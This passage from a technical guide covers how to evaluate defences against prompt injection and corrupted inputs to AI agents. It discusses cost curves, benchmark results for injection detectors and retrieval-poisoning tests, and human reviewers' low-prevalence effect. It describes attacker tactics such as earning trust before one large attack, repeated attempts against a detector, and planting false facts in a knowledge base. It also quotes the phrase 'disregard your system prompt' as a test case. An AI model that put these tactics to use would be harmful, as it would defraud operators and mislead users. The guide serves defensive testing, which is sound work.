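An attacker can also supply sound inputs until the system relaxes, and then attack once. Suppose following a sound input from a source brings a gain of 1. The source supplies 1,000 of them, followed by a false payment request that costs 20,000. The total is

1,000 × 1 − 20,000 = −19,000

or an average of −19 per input, although 99.9% of the inputs were sound.

The source's record wouldn't have justified that payment even if corruption were random. If all corruption rates were equally likely to begin with, 1,000 sound inputs in a row make the odds 1,001 to 1 that the next one is sound, but the cost rule requires 20,000 to 1 when the harm is 20,000 times the gain. The record provides even less assurance against an attacker who is waiting for the right moment.

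Hedge's guarantee isn't useful here because it assumes losses between 0 and 1. If results range from a gain of 1 to a loss of 20,000, its bound for 10,000 inputs rises from 74 to about 1.5 million, while following 10,000 sound inputs gains only 10,000.

Randomly checking a fixed share of inputs, however good the source's record, works well alongside a trust ceiling, which limits the harm that any unchecked input can do. Suppose a source turns bad after 1,000 sound inputs and keeps attacking until a check catches it, and nobody would otherwise notice the damage. The operator can check 10% of inputs at random, check every input that could do more than 100 units of harm, or do both.

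| Safeguard | Harm per successful attack | Average number of successful attacks | Average total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | No limit | No limit |
| Random checks | 20,000 | 9 | 180,000 |
| Trust ceiling | 100 | No limit | No limit |
| Both | 100 | 9 | 900 |

With both safeguards, the average harm is slightly less than the 1,000 that the operator gained from the source earlier. The random checks on those 1,000 inputs cost about 20 if each check costs 0.2. But in about one case in twenty, at least 29 attacks succeed, for a total harm of 2,900 or more. Checking 20% of inputs instead of 10% reduces the average number of successful attacks from nine to four.

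The operator can raise the ceiling as a source proves useful. A source can't cause a net loss if the total harm it could do before the operator stops it is never more than half of what the operator has gained from it. An attacker with many accounts would have to earn trust separately for each one, which is a much stricter requirement than ClawHub's rule that a publisher's GitHub account be at least a week old. The operator should count only real gains, because an attacker can easily produce a thousand correct but useless answers. A ceiling that keeps rising also rewards attackers for waiting, so the operator should set a maximum that applies however good a source's record is.

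## Testing a policy across the range of possible rates

Whichever policy an operator chooses, someone has to approve it before deployment, usually without knowing the corruption rate it will meet. A single accuracy figure is little help, because it holds only for the mix of sound and corrupted inputs in the test. Testing each class separately takes no more work and gives a result for every rate:

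1. Fix the whole policy, including its thresholds, before the test.
2. Run it on sound inputs from the sources it will use in deployment, and record the average score.
3. Run it on corrupted inputs, including attacks written to evade it, and record that average separately. Attackers can choose the kind of attack that does the most damage, so keep a separate average for each kind.
4. Weight the two averages by 1 − ε and ε to get the score at every rate.
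5. Do the same for the simplest alternatives, such as following everything or ignoring everything, and note the rates at which the lines cross.
6. Compare those crossing points with the range of rates that audits and estimates allow.

Estimated crossing points have sampling errors too. In the running example, "always follow" and "follow unless flagged" cross at a corruption rate of 7.7%. Suppose a tester compares them on 400 sound and 400 corrupted passages. On sound passages, using the detector lowers the score by 0.08 points per question, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. That margin alone means the true crossing point could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. The tester would need more sound passages to narrow this range, since extra corrupted ones would hardly help.

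### Cost curves

The costs of mistakes are often as uncertain as the corruption rate. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, describes cost curves, a method developed with Chris Drummond that combines both unknowns into one number between 0 and 1. With H for the harm of following a corrupted input and G for the gain lost by ignoring a sound one, that number is

x = εH / (εH + (1 − ε)G)

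A detector's expected cost is ε × (1 − TPR) × H for missed attacks plus (1 − ε) × FPR × G for false alarms. Dividing by the largest possible cost, εH + (1 − ε)G, gives

normalised cost = (1 − TPR) × x + FPR × (1 − x)

A policy's error rate is a straight line when plotted against x, the share of inputs that are corrupted. The line runs from the false positive rate (FPR) at x = 0 to the share of attacks missed at x = 1. Following every input gives a line that rises from 0 to 1, and ignoring every input gives a line that falls from 1 to 0. At each value of x, the best policy is the one with the lowest line.

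For the detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the line runs from 0.05 to 0.10 and is the lowest of the three when x is between 0.053 and 0.905. The graph is the same whether the harm is ten or a hundred times the gain, but that range of x corresponds to different corruption rates. They run from 0.55% to 49% if the harm is ten times the gain, as in the second section, and from 0.06% to 8.7% if it is a hundred times the gain.

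Holte compares two classifiers for credit applications, a full decision tree and a tree that uses only one feature. Their cost lines cross at about x = 0.45, with the full tree lower to the left and the one-feature tree lower to the right, so the more complex classifier is not always better.

A detector with a continuous score has one line for each threshold. According to *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025), the original cost curve plots the lowest of these lines at each point. That curve describes a policy accurately only if the operator will reset the threshold whenever the rate changes. If the threshold is fixed, the person approving the policy should look at that threshold's own line, which may be far above the curve at some rates.

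### The ROC convex hull

Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, present the same choice on a different graph. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) graph plots the TPR against the FPR, so each detector at a given threshold is one point. All points on a line with the slope

(1 − ε)G / (εH)

have the same expected cost. The best detector is the one that such a line touches first when it moves in from the top left corner. In Provost and Fawcett's example, negative cases outnumber positive ones by five to one. If both mistakes cost the same, the slope is 5, which favours a detector with few false alarms. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5, and a detector that catches more is better.

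The convex hull is the outline that a rubber band would form around all the points. A detector that is not on the upper left part of this outline is never the best choice, whatever the rate and the costs. Take three detectors, with the harm again ten times the gain:

| Policy | FPR | TPR | Corruption rates at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow everything | 0% | 0% | Below 0.17% |
| Detector A | 1% | 60% | 0.17% to 2.5% |
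| Detector B | 5% | 70% | None |
| Detector C | 10% | 95% | 2.5% to 64% |
| Ignore everything | 100% | 100% | Above 64% |

Detector B lies below the line between A and C. An operator who can accept an FPR of 5% could use A for a random five in nine inputs and C for the rest, and catch about 76% of attacks instead of B's 70%. Provost and Fawcett therefore suggest keeping every detector on the hull and choosing among them once the conditions are known.

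Holte acknowledges that cost curves don't handle changes within a class. The ROC graph has the same limit, so the checks for label shift still have to come first.

### High test scores and blocked clean prompts

Developers of injection detectors often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the TPR. Like precision, F1 changes with the share of attacks in the test. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim tested seven detectors on 3,918 held-out prompts, 53% of them injections, and on clean prompts about security. They took 872 of these security prompts from public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote another 600 that were meant to be difficult. They trained the first three detectors in the table themselves, and the other four are off the shelf.

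| Detector | F1, held-out test | Public clean prompts blocked | Written clean prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.966 | 46% | 33% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46% | 48% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31% | 48% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8% | 41% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 83% | 77% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.539 | 10% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 24% | 10% |

The detector with the best F1 blocked almost a third of the public security prompts. The word-count detector gave a 72% probability of injection to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. False positives were also more common in the formats that agents read. When Shire and Kim wrapped clean security prompts in JSON, a common format for tool outputs, DeBERTa-v3 blocked 72% of them.

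None of the three trained detectors had a threshold that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and blocked at most 10% of the public prompts. DeBERTa-v3 gave about a third of all clean security prompts an injection probability above 90%, so these prompts were far from the decision boundary.

Shire and Kim then added 419 clean, security-related examples to the training data. DeBERTa-v3's FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. DistilBERT's fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on their own prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones. A developer who tested the remedy only on prompts like those used for training would have concluded that the problem was solved. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. Shire and Kim did not try training on examples that resembled the public prompts, which might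 work better.

These are rates for deliberately difficult prompts, and ordinary users may seldom write such prompts. On the clean prompts in the held-out test, DeBERTa-v3 had an FPR of only about 1.2%. But even that is too high when attacks are rare:

| Clean prompts per injection | DeBERTa-v3 precision | DistilBERT precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
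| 999 to 1 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

All of DeBERTa-v3's figures correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 75, so this is the base-rate effect that Axelsson described for network intrusions. If 5% of clean prompts were like the public security prompts, the false positive rate would rise to about 2.8%, and precision at 999 to 1 would fall from 7% to about 3.5%.

### Comparing detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate

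An operator who can tolerate only a few false alarms should set that limit first and then compare how many attacks each detector catches within it. Overall measures such as macro-F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) and ROC-AUC (the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random clean prompt) can rank the detectors differently. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on several outside collections, the largest of which had 1,993 attacks and 1,993 clean prompts.

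| Detector | Macro-F1 | ROC-AUC | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embeddings with hand-written rules | 0.730 | 0.803 | 6% | 24% |
| Embeddings, with a second model for unclear cases | 0.726 | 0.769 | 0% | 7% |
| Word counts | 0.673 | 0.743 | 4% | 15% |
| RoBERTa | 0.643 | 0.840 | 10% | 31% |
| RoBERTa with hand-written rules | 0.637 | 0.812 | 12% | 31% |

The detector with the best macro-F1 caught half as many attacks at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) as the detector with the worst. ROC-AUC is a better guide to performance at this rate, but it isn't reliable, because it averages over all thresholds while a 1% limit involves only the highest scores. The embeddings with a second model had a higher ROC-AUC than the word counts, yet caught no attacks at a 1% FPR.

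The results also depend on which clean prompts are used. ProtectAI v2, which Akinrele and Gowda included for comparison, caught 33% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate on this collection, but 0.3% on another where the clean prompts contained suspicious words.

Akinrele and Gowda's test on prompts similar to the training data included only 40 clean prompts. One false alarm among 40 is a false positive rate (FPR) of 2.5%, so their results for a 1% FPR on this test are actually for no false alarms. A tester needs 20,000 clean inputs to see about 20 false alarms at an FPR of 0.1%, which is enough for a rough estimate.

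### Errors over a whole task

A low FPR per input can still be too high for an agent that reads many inputs in one task. If the detector has an FPR of 1% and stops the task at the first flag, the chance that it blocks a clean task with ten tool outputs is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

| FPR per output | Clean tasks blocked: 10 outputs | 50 outputs | 200 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Nearly all |
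| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

If each task has 50 outputs, the detector needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 5,000 to block at most 1% of clean tasks. By the 3/n rule, confirming that rate takes about 15,000 sound outputs with no false alarms.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a detector may flag almost everything one tool returns because of its format. It would then block fewer tasks overall than calculated, but nearly every task that uses that tool. Testers should therefore measure the false alarm rate per output and also run complete clean tasks to count how many finish.

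Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an attack gets through. A detector with a TPR of 90% misses one attack in ten, but an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it. If the first flag blocks the attacker's source, that chance falls to 10%, because the first attempt has to go undetected.

### Testing with a degraded knowledge base

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested retrieval with different kinds of corruption. They turned questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, into short reference articles. A language model then wrote twelve corrupted versions of each article, covering four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. Five models each answered 700 questions under each of 15 conditions. In the "mixed" condition, the retriever searched all versions together, and about 79% of the passages it returned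 were corrupted.

The figures for false facts are averages across the three levels of severity. Retrieval is more accurate than the model's own knowledge when the share of questions with false passages is below the value in the last column, which comes from applying the test procedure to the results.

| Model | Own knowledge | Clean passages | Mixed | False facts | Retrieval is better below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
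| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 82.4% | 52.2% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 95.0% | 74.7% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 91.3% | 50.4% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 81.6% | 29.9% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 74.7% | 27.2% | 79% |

The five models are within 1.4 points of each other when the passages are clean, so a test on a clean knowledge base would not show which one to choose. A model's built-in knowledge is also a poor guide, since Qwen3-32B had more of it than Claude Opus 4.6 but was 45 points less accurate when the passages contained false facts.

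The mixed results don't show the worst case because they include kinds of corruption that do little harm. Replacing an article's content with related but useless text lowered accuracy by at most 5 points on average, while false facts lowered it by 25 to 71 points. The correct article was also sometimes among the passages, which let models recover. A tester who reported only the mixed condition would give Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy as 95%, but an attacker who planted false facts for every question could lower it to 75%.

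Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily as the errors became more obvious. When the passages contradicted the right answer, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% with both subtle and obvious contradictions, but 41% with moderate ones. The language model that wrote the passages also assigned the severity levels, and nobody checked them, so the pattern may come from how it wrote the texts. The scores with uncorrupted text are also higher than most systems would reach, because each article contained the answer to a test question, so the comparisons between conditions are more informative than the percentages themselves.

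### Reviewers who rarely see an attack

Many policies send doubtful inputs to a person, whose error rate also changes with the corruption rate. In visual search experiments, people looking for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which lowering the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people miss four times as large a share of the targets.

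Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, collected 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Miss rates in this field typically rise from about 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rarer and nothing else changes, and professional radiologists and baggage screeners show the effect too. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking identity documents, found a similar effect even when targets were not very rare. Participants made more errors on whichever kind of document, fake or genuine, made up only 20% of the cases.

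There is much less evidence for e-mail. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave each participant in a simulated office job 300 messages, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. According to the security company Kaspersky, the experiment had 33 participants, all students. Each participant in the 1% group saw only three attacks, so the result for that group rests on few cases. Detection also depends on more than rarity, since *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* found that people were least accurate on phishing messages that resembled ordinary mail.

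A better filter makes the remaining attacks rarer, so people are more likely to miss each one. Sawyer and Hancock call this the prevalence paradox. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 e-mails are attacks and reviewers miss 10% of them, or 200. A filter that stops 95% of attacks leaves 100, about 1% of the remaining mail. If reviewers now miss 40% of those, 40 attacks succeed. The filter is still well worth having, but testing reviewers at the original 20% attack rate would have predicted only 10 successful attacks.

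Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe a consistent finding that people demand more evidence before they report a rare target, while their ability to tell targets from other items stays about the same. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people at target rates of 10% and 50% and attributed the misses to lapses of attention. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, the effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right, perhaps because this feedback taught them how rare targets were.

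Many remedies have failed, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Adding known targets works better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays had one. Students found a larger share of the ordinary targets when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with known targets into 250 ordinary ones, or inserted a short block where half the displays had targets. The short-block method replicated an earlier experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, although *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that they had risen in Wolfe's experiment.

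In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, people searched for two letters, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared among the known targets. An operator who plants test attacks in a reviewer's queue should therefore vary them and include the kinds the detector misses. But planted attacks may be no better than a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

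Reviewers can learn what attacks look like by training on sets where half the inputs are attacks, but their scores on those sets will probably overstate the share of attacks they catch at work. The cost rule in the second section assumed that a check always reveals the truth. If reviewers miss 40% of corrupted inputs, a check prevents only 60% of the harm. With a harm of 10 and a check that costs 0.2, checking is better than following the input unchecked only when the chance of corruption is above 3.3%, instead of the 2% for perfect checks.

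An audit is also a search for rare targets. If reviewers miss 40% of them, the upper limit on the corruption rate from a clean sample of n inputs rises from 3/n to about 5/n. The operator can measure the miss rate during the audit by planting attacks and removing them before counting.

### Diagnosing a policy in use

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Most flags are false, although the detector had a high F1 | Attacks are much rarer than in the test | Recalculate precision at the audited rate |
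| The policy does worse than following everything | The corruption rate is below the crossing point | Compare an audit with the crossing point and its margin |
| The share flagged jumps after a software update | A tool's new output format has raised the FPR | Label a sample of flagged outputs from that tool |
| The estimated corruption rate is negative | The assumed FPR is too high for current inputs | Measure the FPR again on sound inputs from deployment |
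| Users complain about blocked security questions | The clean test prompts resembled the training data | Test on clean prompts from other sources |
| Many clean tasks stop halfway | False alarms add up over the outputs | Run complete clean tasks and count flags by tool |
| Average accuracy is good, but answers on one subject are wrong | An attacker has targeted that subject | Read the passages retrieved for those questions |
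| Reviewers approve nearly everything | Attacks are rare, or reviewers have stopped noticing them | Plant varied test attacks and measure the miss rate |
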